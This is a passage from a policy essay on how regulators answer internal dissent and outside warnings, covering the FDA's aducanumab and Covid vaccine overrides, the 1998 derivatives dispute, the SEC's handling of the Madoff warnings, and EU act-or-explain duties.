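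The committee met on 6 November 2020. The questions, which appear in draft in FDA's *Peripheral and Central Nervous System Drugs Advisory Committee (PCNS) Meeting* (2020), steered the members towards the successful trial, Study 302. In one, the FDA told them to judge it "without regard for Study 301". In the last, the FDA asked whether it was "reasonable to consider Study 302 as primary evidence of effectiveness", given the agency's further analyses of Studies 301 and 302, a smaller early trial and the drug's effects on the biology of the disease. Nobody voted yes, ten members voted no and one was uncertain.

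The committee also voted on whether Biogen had strong evidence that the drug affected the underlying disease process. Five members said yes and six were uncertain, according to BioSpace's *FDA Advisory Committee Rejects Biogen's Alzheimer's Treatment*. This vote attracted less attention, but its question was the closest to the basis on which the FDA later approved the drug.

The FDA approved aducanumab on 7 June 2021. Billy Dunn, who ran the agency's neuroscience office, explained the decision that day in a letter to the committee's chair, *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer's disease* (Dunn, 2021). He accepted that the conflicting trials left uncertainty about whether patients would benefit, and did not say that the committee had misjudged Study 302. But the FDA had found substantial evidence that the drug cleared amyloid plaque, and it considered this clearance reasonably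 likely to predict a benefit. Biogen would have to confirm the benefit in another trial. Dunn acknowledged that the committee had not directly discussed accelerated approval.

That was an understatement, because Dunn had told the members at the meeting that the FDA was "not using the amyloid as a surrogate for efficacy". The agency had also said in its 2018 guidance that there was no sufficiently reliable evidence that an effect on such markers would predict a benefit. The FDA later told Congress that new data on two similar drugs had influenced its thinking, and that some of this data had not been available when the committee met. New evidence is a good reason both to change position and to ask the committee again.

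The FDA (2021) described its staff's disagreement at length in the summary memo. Tristan Massie, the statistician who reviewed the drug, recommended against approval. He argued that only the analyses Biogen had specified before seeing the results were valid, and those gave one positive trial and one negative one. He said that searching the failed trial for patients who seemed to do better could not cancel its result. He also found no compelling correlation across individual patients between plaque removal and slower decline. This objection was the most damaging to the eventual decision, because accelerated approval depended on plaque removal predicting benefit.

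Other reviewers disagreed with him. Kevin Krudys, the clinical reviewer, and the clinical pharmacology team recommended ordinary approval. The pharmacologists ran simulations and concluded that Study 302's result was very unlikely to be a false positive. They also found that the link between plaque removal and slower decline was consistent with results for other drugs that target amyloid. Dunn was therefore choosing between two groups of his agency's experts, which is easier to defend than overruling all of them.

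Within weeks, three members of the advisory committee resigned in protest. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard Medical School, called the approval "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history". Later evidence on amyloid was mixed. In September 2022 the makers of lecanemab, another drug that clears amyloid, reported that it had slowed patients' decline in a large trial. Two months later, Roche's gantenerumab failed in two trials. The FDA's theory about plaque was therefore more reasonable than some critics allowed, but the later trials don't show that aducanumab itself worked.

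### What the memos revealed and what took investigators

The FDA posted its main memos on 22 June 2021, 15 days after the approval, according to BioPharma-Reporter's *Insights into FDA's decision to approve Biogen's Aduhelm* (2021). Redaction may explain why this took longer than 48 hours. MDedge reported that the remaining scientific reviews were still to come. Even so, readers could already learn that the FDA's statisticians had opposed the approval, and why.

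The rest took much longer. In December 2022, the staff of the House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees published *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval*, the result of an 18-month investigation in which they reviewed more than 500,000 pages from the FDA and Biogen.

| What outsiders learned | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| The committee's questions and votes | Public meeting, November 2020 |
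| The statistician's case against approval | FDA memos, June 2021 |
| The head of biostatistics opposed any form of approval | FDA memos, June 2021 |
| The FDA and Biogen had at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges in a year | Congressional investigation |
| At least 66 of those calls and emails had no official record | Congressional investigation |
| The statisticians stopped receiving invitations to the joint working group after they raised concerns | Internal FDA review, which Congress obtained |
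| An internal council gave unfavourable feedback on ordinary approval before the FDA changed course | Council minutes and FDA answers to Congress |

The published memos covered the scientific argument well but were much weaker on how the FDA had conducted the review. Its staff and Biogen had written a joint briefing document for the advisory committee, a method the agency had used only nine times before, all for cancer drugs. In October 2020, FDA staff asked Biogen to move an agency-drafted paragraph into the company's own section. The statisticians learned of the document two or three days before their comments were due. The FDA's own reviewers of the episode concluded in May 2021 that a joint document had been inappropriate when its offices disagreed so much. The agency approved the drug eight days later without disclosing that conclusion.

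FDA officials and congressional investigators gave different accounts of when the agency began considering accelerated approval. Officials told Reuters that the committee's vote was a "reset point" that prompted them to consider it (*FDA documents show struggle over approval of new Alzheimer's drug from Biogen*, reprinted in Lincoln Daily News). Patrizia Cavazzoni, who ran the drug centre, described almost seven months of discussion. But the House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees found that the FDA had not seriously considered accelerated approval until after the council met on 7 April 2021. Senior officials supported the idea on 26 April and told Biogen two days later. BioPharma Dive reported that Sylvia Collins, who ran the biostatistics office, was the only dissenter at the 26 April meeting.

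The FDA's published reasons may have been sincere, but outsiders would have read them differently if they had known that officials adopted them within three weeks of failing to win support for ordinary approval. A duty to publish the reasons for a decision does not usually require an agency to list the reasons it tried first.

The FDA initially approved aducanumab for anyone with Alzheimer's, although Biogen had tested it only in people at an early stage of the disease. Agency staff had suggested the broad label, and Biogen accepted it despite private misgivings. Even with subpoena power and half a million pages of documents, congressional staff never established who at the FDA had recommended the broad label or whether colleagues had objected. The FDA narrowed the label a month after approval, following public criticism.

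No court or legislature reversed the approval, but those who would have had to pay for the drug mostly refused. Several large medical centres and the Department of Veterans Affairs declined to offer it, and in April 2022 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, limited coverage to patients in approved studies. Biogen sold only $3 million worth of the drug in 2021, and it halved the initial price of $56,000 a year. In January 2024 it announced that it would abandon aducanumab and end the confirmatory trial, which the FDA had given it until August 2029 to complete. Biogen said the decision had nothing to do with safety or effectiveness. Sales stopped that November, and the trial ended without the promised answer about whether the drug helps patients.

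Insurers and hospitals had their own experts and a strong reason to read the file. They could also act on it without proving that the FDA had broken any law. This advantage is unusual, since a regulator that permits something dangerous to bystanders may face no similar group of buyers who can refuse it.

### Prasad's overrides on Covid vaccines

Vinay Prasad, a cancer specialist and critic of pandemic policy, took over the FDA's vaccine centre in May 2025. His predecessor, Peter Marks, had been forced out over disagreements with Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a longtime opponent of vaccines. Within a month, Prasad overrode his reviewers on two Covid vaccines, Novavax's Nuvaxovid and Moderna's mNEXSPIKE.

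FDA reviewers wanted to approve both Covid-19 vaccines for everyone aged 12 and over. About 30 of the agency's scientists backed this for Novavax's vaccine, according to Owermohle and Goodman in *Top FDA vaccine official rejected broad use of Covid-19 shots, documents show*. The scientists relied partly on a trial in 30,000 adults, and concluded on 1 April that the data met the legal requirements. Prasad, the agency's top vaccine official, limited both vaccines to people aged 65 and over, and to people aged 12 to 64 with a condition that put them at high risk.

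In *Center Director Decisional Memo*, Prasad (2025) gave five pages of reasons for his decision on Novavax's vaccine. The trials showing that Covid vaccines worked dated from 2020 and 2021, before the omicron variants appeared and most people had some immunity. Since then, the FDA had relied on antibody levels and on observational studies, which compare people who chose vaccination with people who did not. He objected that nobody had established how much protection a rise in antibodies gives, and that people who keep getting vaccinated tend to be healthier anyway. The disease had also become about ten times less deadly per infection, so he argued that a healthy person under 65 had little to gain, and that even a rare side effect, such as inflammation of the heart muscle, might outweigh the benefit. He asked Novavax to run a placebo-controlled trial in healthy people aged 50 to 64.

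Prasad (2025) made much the same case about Moderna's vaccine on 30 May in *Center Director Override Memo*. He added that only 5,706 people had received the vaccine in its largest trial, too few to rule out uncommon harms.

These are serious arguments, and outsiders could answer them. Daniel Griffin, an infectious disease specialist at Columbia, replied that heart inflammation had become rare once doctors spaced the doses further apart, and that Covid itself causes it more often in unvaccinated people. Peter Lurie, a former FDA associate commissioner, objected that Prasad had made a policy decision that belonged to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the agency that recommends who should be vaccinated. Lurie had a point, because most of Prasad's argument concerned whether a small benefit was worth an uncertain risk. Prasad's reviewers had no special authority over that choice,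 but it was not obviously his to make either. A health department spokesman denied that Prasad had overruled the scientists, saying he had evaluated the evidence and made a judgement.

Publication also lets readers check the footnotes. In the Novavax memo, Prasad cited two analyses suggesting that vaccinating low-risk people did more harm than good. Tracy Beth Høeg, the commissioner's special assistant, co-wrote both, and Prasad and Marty Makary, the commissioner, co-wrote one. Anyone weighing the memo against the work of 30 reviewers would want to know this, though it does not make the analyses wrong. Prasad repeated the claim in the Moderna memo with the same footnote numbers, but there both notes cite an article by him and Makary announcing their new vaccine policy, which looks like a careless copying error.

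The FDA explained much less about the weeks before Prasad arrived. Its deadline for deciding on Novavax's vaccine was 1 April. FDA's *Addendum to the Summary Basis for Regulatory Action (SBRA)* (2025) records that the acting head of the vaccine centre and another official, whose details the agency has blacked out, asked that day for the approval to be paused. The addendum mentions "concerns" and a need for more information but does not give reasons for the pause. On 17 April the agency asked for another trial, and in May it asked for a narrower label. Novavax agreed and formally revised its application on 16 May, the date of Prasad's memo. Because the FDA had, on paper, approved what the company applied for, nobody had to explain the six-week delay and Novavax had no refusal to challenge.

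The public learned of the two overrides on 2 July 2025. *FDA vaccine official restricted COVID vaccine approvals*, an Associated Press report in the Marshall Independent, gives that day as the memos' release date, although CBS News dates the release of the Moderna documents to June. The 30-day deadline seems to have applied to Novavax's vaccine, and if it did, the FDA missed it by more than two weeks. The reviewers' conclusions were also released, so readers could compare them with Prasad's.

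Marks said he had written fewer than one override a year as head of the vaccine centre. One approved a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. Prasad later announced a safety review of the therapy after at least two patients died, according to the Washington Examiner's *Top FDA official rejects COVID-19 vaccines, citing unknown risks* (2025). Lurie had never before seen an official restrict a product that reviewers considered safe and effective. In his experience, overrides usually made a product available when the staff were more cautious, as with eteplirsen.

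In another memo in July, Prasad restricted Moderna's Spikevax vaccine after reviewers had supported it for all children from six months to 11 years, according to BioSpace's *Vinay Prasad Overruled Reviewers on Moderna's COVID-19 Shot for Kids*. In August the FDA approved updated COVID-19 vaccines, and Prasad required more studies. He wrote to Pfizer that antibody levels are only a surrogate, and that inferring a benefit from them "is not gold standard science", as BioSpace's *Prasad Signals Steeper Requirements for COVID-19 Vaccines* reported. In May, however, he had told staff that the agency would always embrace surrogates for very rare and serious diseases with few treatments. The two positions are compatible, because a dying patient may reasonably accept more uncertainty than a healthy one, but they give a great deal of discretion to the official who decides which diseases qualify.

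In February 2026 the FDA refused to begin reviewing Moderna's new flu vaccine. In a letter signed by Prasad, the agency objected that the company had compared its vaccine with a standard-dose one in older people, for whom stronger vaccines exist. The public learned of the refusal from Moderna, which published the letter. The publication law did not apply because the FDA had not approved anything, so the public might not have seen the agency's reasons if Moderna had not released them. About a week later, the FDA agreed to review a revised application. Makary announced in March that Prasad would leave at the end of April.

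### The email about child deaths

In late November 2025 Prasad sent his staff an email claiming that Covid vaccines had killed at least ten children. He proposed requiring large placebo-controlled trials for most new vaccines and called the system for approving flu vaccines an "evidence-based catastrophe". The FDA did not publish the email or the case files behind it. Journalists obtained the email, and KFF Health News' *Inside the FDA's Vaccine Uproar* described it.

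The claim relied on reports to a national database that anyone can add to. A report shows that a child died after vaccination, and investigators then have to determine whether the vaccine caused the death. Prasad said his staff had done this, but outsiders had no case histories or methods to examine. Another internal FDA memo, dated 5 December, reportedly put the number of deaths between zero and seven. The health department said it had no final count and would soon release its data. For comparison, the CDC has recorded more than 2,100 deaths of American children from Covid.

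Twelve former FDA commissioners responded on 3 December in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They called the claims and the proposed policy a threat to "evidence-based vaccine policy and public health security", and warned that requiring new trials for every update would leave people unprotected against fast-changing viruses. Califf, whom Prasad had quoted as an ally in both his May memos, told KFF Health News that people would be hurt.

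The commissioners could criticize the policy, but they could not check the claim about the ten deaths. Prasad's critics had been able to go through his May memos almost line by line because he had cited public studies and the reviewers' work was also available. In November he made a far more serious claim and gave others much less to check. He also told employees to keep their disagreements private and suggested that those who rejected his core principles should resign. No law required him to do otherwise. The publication duty applies to the approval of a particular product, and his email announced a general policy, though one that could affect every vaccine the FDA handles.

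### How often the FDA departs from its committees

Aducanumab and the Covid vaccines are unusual cases, and two studies give a better idea of what normally happens. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) examined committee recommendations from 2008 to 2015. The FDA disagreed with 22 per cent of them. In three-quarters of those disagreements it was stricter than the committee, for instance by refusing to approve a drug the members had supported.

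Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making on Prescription Drugs*, looked at 409 meetings on human drugs from 2010 to 2021. The FDA's later actions matched 88 per cent of the 298 votes they compared. The agency approved 97 per cent of new drugs after a favourable vote. After an unfavourable vote, it withheld approval from only 67 per cent and approved the rest. Kesselheim, who resigned over aducanumab, co-wrote the paper.

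The studies seem to disagree about whether the FDA is stricter or more lenient than its committees, probably in part because of timing. Daval and colleagues followed the drugs until November 2022, so they counted a drug that the agency first rejected and later approved as a match with a favourable vote. The FDA may often be stricter at first and then approve the drug when the company returns with more data. An unfavourable vote is evidently easier to overcome than the overall figure of 88 per cent suggests.

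Neither study can show whether the FDA was right to disagree. Counting votes also misses cases in which the agency asks the wrong question. The FDA could say that it had accepted the committee's answer about Study 302 and approved aducanumab on a ground the committee had not voted on. Officials who write the questions therefore have some control over whether a decision looks like an override.

### Rejection letters and fewer committees

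For decades the FDA treated its letters rejecting drugs as confidential, and the public relied on what companies chose to announce. In 2015, FDA researchers led by Lurie compared the letters with the companies' press releases and found that the releases left out about 85 per cent of the agency's concerns about safety and effectiveness. In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 old letters, mostly about products it had later approved. In September it added 89 more, including some for applications that were pending or withdrawn, and promised to publish future letters soon after sending them.

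This fills part of the gap that Congress left when it tied publication to approval. Investors and patients can now see why the FDA rejected a drug, and rival scientists can question the agency's standards. But a later commissioner could drop the policy. The letters also give only the agency's final position. If a centre director rejects a vaccine that the reviewers wanted to approve, the public may see the director's objections without seeing the reviewers' case.

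Public committee meetings have become less common. Daval and colleagues counted 50 meetings on human drugs in 2012 and 18 a year in 2020 and 2021. In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, who then ran the drug centre, said that the FDA wanted to stop convening committees to vote on individual drugs. He considered them largely redundant now that the agency was publishing its rejection letters.

The letters are a poor replacement for advisory committees because they appear after the FDA has decided. A committee makes the agency present its evidence while the decision is still open, and the members' doubts are public whatever the official then does. Congress has done little to protect this process, since the FDA can skip the committee if it summarises its reasons in the approval letter. If the FDA had skipped the committee for aducanumab, outsiders would have learned of the statisticians' objections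 about two weeks after the approval, and no committee members would have had reason to resign.

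## Financial warnings without a duty to answer: derivatives and the Madoff fraud

When the FDA approves a drug over its reviewers' objections, the law requires it to publish the disagreement. No such law covered two warnings that American financial officials rejected between 1998 and 2008. Brooksley Born, the head of a federal agency, asked whether privately traded derivatives needed more regulation. Harry Markopolos, a Boston investment analyst, told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that Bernard Madoff was probably running a fraud. Born's opponents gave their reasons in public, though no one required them to. The SEC gave Markopolos no answer, and its reasons became public only after Madoff confessed.

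### Born's questions and the reply

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or a share price. Some derivatives trade on exchanges, while others are "over-the-counter", meaning that two parties agree to them privately. Most over-the-counter derivatives are swaps, in which the parties exchange payments. Born's agency, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), had exempted most swaps from its rules in 1993. In May 1998 it published a concept release, a list of questions that an agency asks before deciding whether to propose a rule.

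The CFTC's release, *Over-the-Counter Derivatives* (1998), argued that the market had outgrown the exemptions. The face value of outstanding interest rate and currency contracts had risen by 154 per cent in two and a half years, to $28.7 trillion, although their market value was only about three per cent of that. Congress's auditors had counted 360 substantial losses among users of derivatives. The CFTC asked, among other things, whether dealers should register, hold capital and report their trades. It said it had "no preconceived result in mind" and might loosen its rules instead. Any new restriction would apply only to contracts made afterwards.

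Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin, Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan and SEC chairman Arthur Levitt objected the same day. In a short joint statement, they expressed "grave concerns", questioned the CFTC's jurisdiction and said they were prepared to seek legislation. They had not been surprised. Records in *How Clinton Team Thwarted Effort to Regulate Derivatives*, published years later by the watchdog group POGO, describe a tense meeting about derivatives the month before.

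Their main worry was legal. Futures generally had to trade on an exchange, so if a swap counted as a future, the losing side might argue that the contract was illegal and refuse to pay. The SEC told Congress that the CFTC could impose broad rules only by concluding that swaps were futures or commodity options. The U.S. Treasury complained that the release had "cast the shadow of regulatory uncertainty over an otherwise thriving market". It also quoted the swap dealers' trade association, which said that earlier legal doubts had driven business offshore.

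This was a serious objection. The CFTC had tried to address it by stating that the release did not change the legal status of any existing contract, but a trader trying to get out of a bad swap could still have cited the agency's questions. The joint statement did not mention the CFTC's assurances, and it came more than two months before the deadline for public comments.

Treasury then proposed a bill to stop the CFTC from acting. Born (1998), in *Testimony of Brooksley Born*, urged senators to consider the bill very carefully. She had told the House a week earlier that a similar bill would prevent the CFTC from acting even in a market emergency. In September, Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with very large derivatives positions, came so close to collapse that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York organised a rescue by the fund's creditors. In October, Congress nevertheless barred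 the CFTC from issuing most new rules on swaps until 30 March 1999.

The chairmen of the two congressional agriculture committees, which oversee the CFTC, asked the President's Working Group on Financial Markets for a study. The group consisted of the heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the CFTC. Born had left by the time it reported in November 1999, and her successor, William Rainer, signed the report with the others.

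*Over-the-Counter Derivatives Markets and the Commodity Exchange Act* (1999), by the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, gave much fuller reasons than the joint statement had. It found "no compelling evidence of problems" with private swaps that would justify regulating them under the CFTC's statute. The group reasoned that the users were sophisticated, most contracts were hard to manipulate, and other agencies already supervised most of the dealers, directly or indirectly. To keep one firm's failure from spreading, it relied mainly on "private counterparty discipline", meaning that firms would be careful about whom they traded with. Some dealers belonged to insurance companies and other firms outside banking and securities regulation, but they had a small share of the market, so the group recommended monitoring them but no legislation.

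Congress broadly followed this approach in the Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000*. But the Act also exempted most private energy trading, even though the Working Group had advised against a general exclusion for commodities in finite supply because traders can corner them. Congress did not have to explain why it departed from this advice.

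### Checking the reasons against the crisis

The Working Group had put its reasons in writing, so anyone could compare them with what happened next. A derivatives unit of the insurer AIG sold credit default swaps, contracts in which the seller pays if a borrower or a bond defaults. By 2005 the unit had begun to build up an exposure to mortgage-related securities that reached $79 billion. AIG's trading partners trusted its top credit rating and did not require collateral at the start. The government had to rescue AIG in September 2008 and eventually committed more than $180 billion. The Office of Thrift Supervision, which had reviewed the 1999 report and supported its conclusions, was by then supervising AIG's parent company.

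The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, reported in January 2011. Six of its ten members called the 2000 Act "a key turning point in the march toward the financial crisis". The other four, all Republican appointees, dissented. Keith Hennessey, Douglas Holtz-Eakin and Bill Thomas thought it too simple to blame weak regulation, since European countries with different rules also had housing bubbles and failing banks. Peter Wallison, who dissented separately, blamed American housing policy. He argued that AIG was the only company known to have failed because of credit default swaps, and that it was an outlier.

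The dissenters have a good case that derivatives did not cause the crisis by themselves. Born's release did not predict the crisis, and it dealt much more with fraud and unwary customers than with a chain of failing banks. But even if AIG was an outlier, it was the kind of dealer the Working Group had considered and decided to leave alone. The group's claim about market share was accurate in 1999. Credit default swaps grew from less than $1 trillion in 2001 to about $60 trillion at the end of 2007, and no law required anyone to check whether the claim was still true.

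On 23 October 2008, Greenspan had to answer for his views before the House oversight committee. He said that people who had relied on lenders' self-interest to protect shareholders, himself especially, were in "a state of shocked disbelief". The chairman, Henry Waxman, read him some of his old statements and asked whether he had been wrong. "Partially," Greenspan replied. He admitted that credit default swaps had serious problems but said other derivatives were working well.

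Waxman could have this exchange because Greenspan had defended his position in public for years. But Greenspan had retired in 2006, after two further terms, and the committee could only embarrass him. Rubin had left for a senior post at Citigroup in 1999. Lawrence Summers, who signed the Working Group's report as Rubin's successor, became director of President Obama's National Economic Council in January 2009. The reasons all three men had given were easy to find and criticise, which damaged their reputations, but they faced few other consequences.

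### What Markopolos told the SEC

Madoff ran a respected brokerage and a much more secretive business managing other people's money. The second business was a Ponzi scheme, which paid investors who withdrew money with what other investors had paid in. He said he bought shares in 30 to 35 large American companies and limited both gains and losses with options, which are rights to buy or sell at a set price. Markopolos's employer wanted a similar product and told him to work out how the strategy operated. According to his *Timeline of Harry Markopolos' Investigation of Madoff Investment Scheme*, four hours of work in February 2000 convinced him that it was fraudulent.

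He warned the SEC five times over the next eight years:

| Date | What he sent | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| May 2000 | Eight pages to the Boston office, arguing that Madoff could not be earning his returns as described | No inquiry |
| March 2001 | The same files, after a call with a Boston official | Boston referred them to New York, which declined to investigate |
| October and November 2005 | *The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud*, with about 30 warning signs | New York opened an inquiry in January 2006 |
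| June 2007 | Documents on a fund that offered investors borrowed money to multiply Madoff's returns | No new inquiry |
| April 2008 | The 2005 submission again, to an official in Washington | No new inquiry |

Markopolos's first submission survives in the SEC's *Requested Files* (2001), the email he used to resend it. He offered three explanations for Madoff's reported returns: Madoff was extraordinarily talented or lucky, the returns were real but came from some other source, or the fund was a Ponzi scheme. Over 87 months, Madoff had reported losses in only three, while the stock market had fallen in 26.

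Markopolos's best argument concerned the options. Madoff said he covered the full value of his shares with options on a stock index. Markopolos thought Madoff was managing $3 billion to $7 billion or more, but on 2 May 2000 all the relevant options to buy on the Chicago exchange covered just $7.9 billion of stock. Even on the lowest estimate, Madoff would have held more than a third of them, and other traders would have noticed. Markopolos wrote that he had "no hard evidence of fraud, just suspicions", and recommended that the SEC visit Madoff.

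By 2005 Markopolos considered a Ponzi scheme "highly likely". He could also be boastful. Skinner (2008), a finance blogger, quotes him telling the SEC that very few people in the world had the mathematical background to manage such products, and that he was one of them. In December 2005 he relayed an offer to meet the investigators from Michael Ocrant, a journalist who had written a sceptical article about Madoff (*Update on Bernard Madoff*, Markopolos, 2005).

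### How the staff closed the case

New York examiners had just finished looking at Madoff's firm when the 2005 submission arrived, and the lawyers asked them about it. One examiner, Peter Lamore, wrote to colleagues that Markopolos was "on a fishing expedition", wanted to make money from the case and lacked their detailed understanding of Madoff's operations. His supervisor, John Nee, replied that there was "still a little mystery as to what Madoff does" but that a Ponzi scheme did not seem likely. The exchange is in *Resubmitted Madoff SEC Meeting.doc* (Lamore, Nee and Markopolos, 2005). Markopolos had asked about a reward, but only if Madoff turned out to be trading ahead of his brokerage customers, and had pointed out that exposing a Ponzi scheme would earn him nothing.

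The lawyers opened an inquiry anyway. *Investigation Closing Narrative* (Suh and Cheung, 2007) records that the staff collected documents from Madoff's firm and two of its largest clients and questioned Madoff, his assistant and people at one of those clients. They found "no evidence of fraud", but also that Madoff should have registered as an investment adviser and that the client had misdescribed his role to its investors. Both firms corrected these violations, which the staff did not think serious enough to pursue.

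The narrative is about a page long and does not address the shortage of options. Simona Suh, the staff lawyer who wrote it, had written in her draft that Madoff "misrepresented" his trading to the earlier examiners. Her supervisor, Meaghan Cheung, preferred to say that he "did not fully disclose" it. The staff did not object to the files eventually being destroyed, and the SEC had already refused a request to release records from the case.

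The SEC wrote to Madoff, his firm and the client that the inquiry was over. It had no duty to tell Markopolos, whose letter had prompted the inquiry. In April 2008, he told another SEC official that Cheung had investigated "but with no result that I am aware of". His email, *$30 Billion Equity Derivatives Hedge Fund Fraud in New York* (forwarded to the inspector general in 2009), also described an investor who had compared Madoff's trade tickets with the public record of option prices, found that none matched, and withdrawn his money.

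### What the inspector general had to reconstruct

Madoff confessed in December 2008. Within days the SEC's chairman asked H. David Kotz, its inspector general, to find out why the agency had dismissed the warnings. *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (Kotz, 2009) describes the investigation. His office searched about 3.7 million emails and questioned 122 people. Some emails were missing because backups had failed or staff had lost or mislabelled the tapes, so he hired a company to recover what it could. Outside consultants repeated parts of the old examinations to see what a competent team would have found. Kotz finished the report, which had more than 450 pages, on 31 August 2009.

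Even so, some of the history could not be recovered. Investigators believed Markopolos had presented his first submission in person to Grant Ward, a senior enforcement official in Boston. Ward testified to the SEC Office of Inspector General (2009) that he had no memory of the meeting or of Markopolos, even after watching him testify to Congress on television. Markopolos's timeline dates his second submission to October 2001, but his email shows he sent the files on 1 March.

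Kotz found that the SEC had received six substantive complaints since 1992, counting all of Markopolos's as one. The others included a warning from a respected hedge fund manager and internal emails from another investment firm, whose staff had worked out that Madoff could not be trading the options he claimed. The SEC conducted three examinations and two investigations without once checking with an independent third party that Madoff's trades existed. The staff came close several times:

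- **1992:** They wanted records from the central depository that holds American shares, but accepted copies from Madoff instead of asking the depository.
- **The first of two examinations in 2004 and 2005:** They drafted a request for trading data to the brokers' self-regulatory body, then decided that the data would take too long to review and never sent it.
- **The second of those examinations:** A financial institution that Madoff said he used reported no activity in his account for the period in question. The official who received the answer did not follow it up.
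- **The 2006 inquiry:** The brokers' body reported that Madoff had no options positions on the date they asked about. They took no further steps.

The last of these answers supported what Markopolos had been saying since 2000, but the closing narrative does not mention it. Kotz found no evidence of bribery or of interference from senior officials. He blamed inexperience, poor planning and a readiness to believe Madoff. One team member testified that she had never worked on a Ponzi scheme case before, according to a transcript the SEC released. Cheung's lawyers at Morvillo Abramowitz pointed out in their *Submission on Behalf of Meaghan Cheung* that Madoff had also fooled experienced investors and several earlier SEC teams. This is a fair defence of Cheung personally, but other private firms had seen the same warning signs and stayed away.

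The failed inquiries also did harm. Madoff told hesitant investors that the SEC had examined him, and some found this reassuring. The SEC had made no public statement about what it had checked, so they could not know that the examiners had never verified his trades. In the derivatives dispute, anyone could test the Working Group's public claim about private discipline against AIG's collapse, but the SEC's finding of "no evidence of fraud" stayed in an internal file until the fraud was over.

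The SEC disciplined eight employees over the Madoff case and dismissed none. These penalties were mild, but they were more than any of the officials who had opposed Born received. The SEC had authority over its own staff, whereas nobody had similar authority over a former Treasury secretary. That probably explains the difference better than the quality of anyone's reasons does.

### Would a duty to answer have helped?

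A duty to explain would probably have made little difference in the derivatives case. The Working Group's report resembles what an official would write under such a duty, and Congress agreed with it. A duty to wait for the public comments might have produced a better first reply than the joint statement. A duty to revisit the reasons would have been more useful, because the argument about insurers depended on a market share that could change. After the crisis, several countries gave new financial stability bodies the power to require regulators to act or explain why they had not, but Born had no such power over her colleagues.

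A duty to answer Markopolos would have been more likely to work. If the staff had needed to explain where Madoff got his options, they would have had to find out, and they already had an answer showing that he held none on one date. A form letter reporting no evidence of fraud would have achieved nothing. Markopolos could also have pointed out mistakes in their reply. Lamore was confident that he understood Madoff's business better than Markopolos did, but nobody who knew options well had the chance to read his reasons and disagree.

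The SEC receives so many warnings that it would struggle to answer each one properly. It reported receiving 45,130 tips, complaints and referrals in the 2024 financial year, including more than 14,000 from two people. Spending an hour on each answer would occupy about 23 full-time employees, which the agency could manage, but an hour is enough only for a form letter. Spending three working days on each would occupy about 540. A public explanation can also warn a fraudster what to hide or ruin an innocent firm, and some informants are anonymous, so the agency has nobody to reply to.

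Kotz wanted the SEC to keep an internal record of why it did or did not act on each tip and who decided, and to have someone experienced in the subject review a complaint before the agency dropped it. According to a review published by the SEC (2009), the examiners had no formal procedures for handling tips at the time of the failed examinations. An internal record would have saved Kotz a good deal of work. But if only the staff and their managers read it, nobody outside the agency can spot a mistaken reason and correct it.

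A regulator could reserve full answers for warnings that make a specific claim it can check. Markopolos's point about the shortage of options would have qualified, but *Pacing the Frontier*, in which AI company employees warned of a general danger, would not. Staff would have to decide which warnings qualify, however, and those who thought Markopolos was fishing might well have wrongly excluded his. A clearer rule would apply only when the agency opens a formal inquiry. It would owe the informant a confidential explanation whenever it closed a case that their warning had started, just as it already tells the firm it investigated. This would have covered the 2006 inquiry with little extra work, since the SEC investigates only a small fraction of its tips. It would not have helped Markopolos in 2000 or 2001, when nobody opened a case, and it would give a busy office another reason not to open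 one.

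## Duties to act or explain: financial stability boards and crash investigators

After the 2008 crisis, legislators in the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom each created a body to monitor risks to the whole financial system, and required regulators to respond to its recommendations. The US Department of Transportation has had a similar duty to respond to crash investigators since the 1970s, and the investigators have used it to press for limits on driver-assistance software.

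An act-or-explain duty usually works like this:

1. An expert body identifies a danger that it thinks calls for action.
2. It sends a recommendation to a named authority, saying what the authority should do.
3. The authority must act or give reasons for not acting, usually by a deadline.
4. The expert body judges the reply or reports the outcome to a legislature.
5. Somebody publishes the exchange, in full or in part.

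The four versions below differ mainly in the last three steps.

| Who recommends | Who must answer | Deadline | Who judges the reply | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Systemic Risk Board | EU bodies, governments and national regulators | Set in each recommendation | The Board, which grades it | The Board decides case by case |
| US Financial Stability Oversight Council | Financial regulators | 90 days | Nobody formally, but the Council reports to Congress | Public comment on the draft recommendation |
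| Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee | The two main UK financial regulators | As soon as reasonably practicable | The Committee | Usually in the Committee's own reports |
| US National Transportation Safety Board | Department of Transportation | 90 days | The Board, which rates it | Recommendation and reply are both public |

### The European rule

EU Regulation 1092/2010 governs the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), whose members include the heads of the national central banks. Under Article 16, the ESRB issues warnings when it identifies significant risks and, "where appropriate", recommendations with a timeline. Article 17 requires recipients of a recommendation to tell the European Parliament, the Council, the Commission and the ESRB what they have done, and to "substantiate any inaction". If the ESRB finds the justification inadequate, it informs the Parliament and the Council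 in confidence.

Under Article 18, the ESRB decides case by case whether to publish a warning or recommendation, after giving the Council enough notice to react. If it publishes a recommendation and later finds the response inadequate, the Parliament may invite the ESRB's chair to present that finding. Governments can therefore object before voters learn of the ESRB's concerns about those governments.

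Article 17 covers recommendations but not warnings, so a government that receives only a warning doesn't have to reply. In 2016 the ESRB warned eight countries about their housing markets. Almost three years later, in June 2019, it concluded that six of them had not done enough and sent them recommendations, which they had to answer.

### Six countries and their mortgages

The ESRB worried that households had borrowed too much against overpriced homes. If prices fell or interest rates rose, borrowers might default or cut their spending, and either could hurt the banks. Its recommendations varied by country and included limits on risky mortgages, more capital for banks and changes to tax rules that encouraged borrowing. Each country had to report by 31 October 2022 for the third and final assessment.

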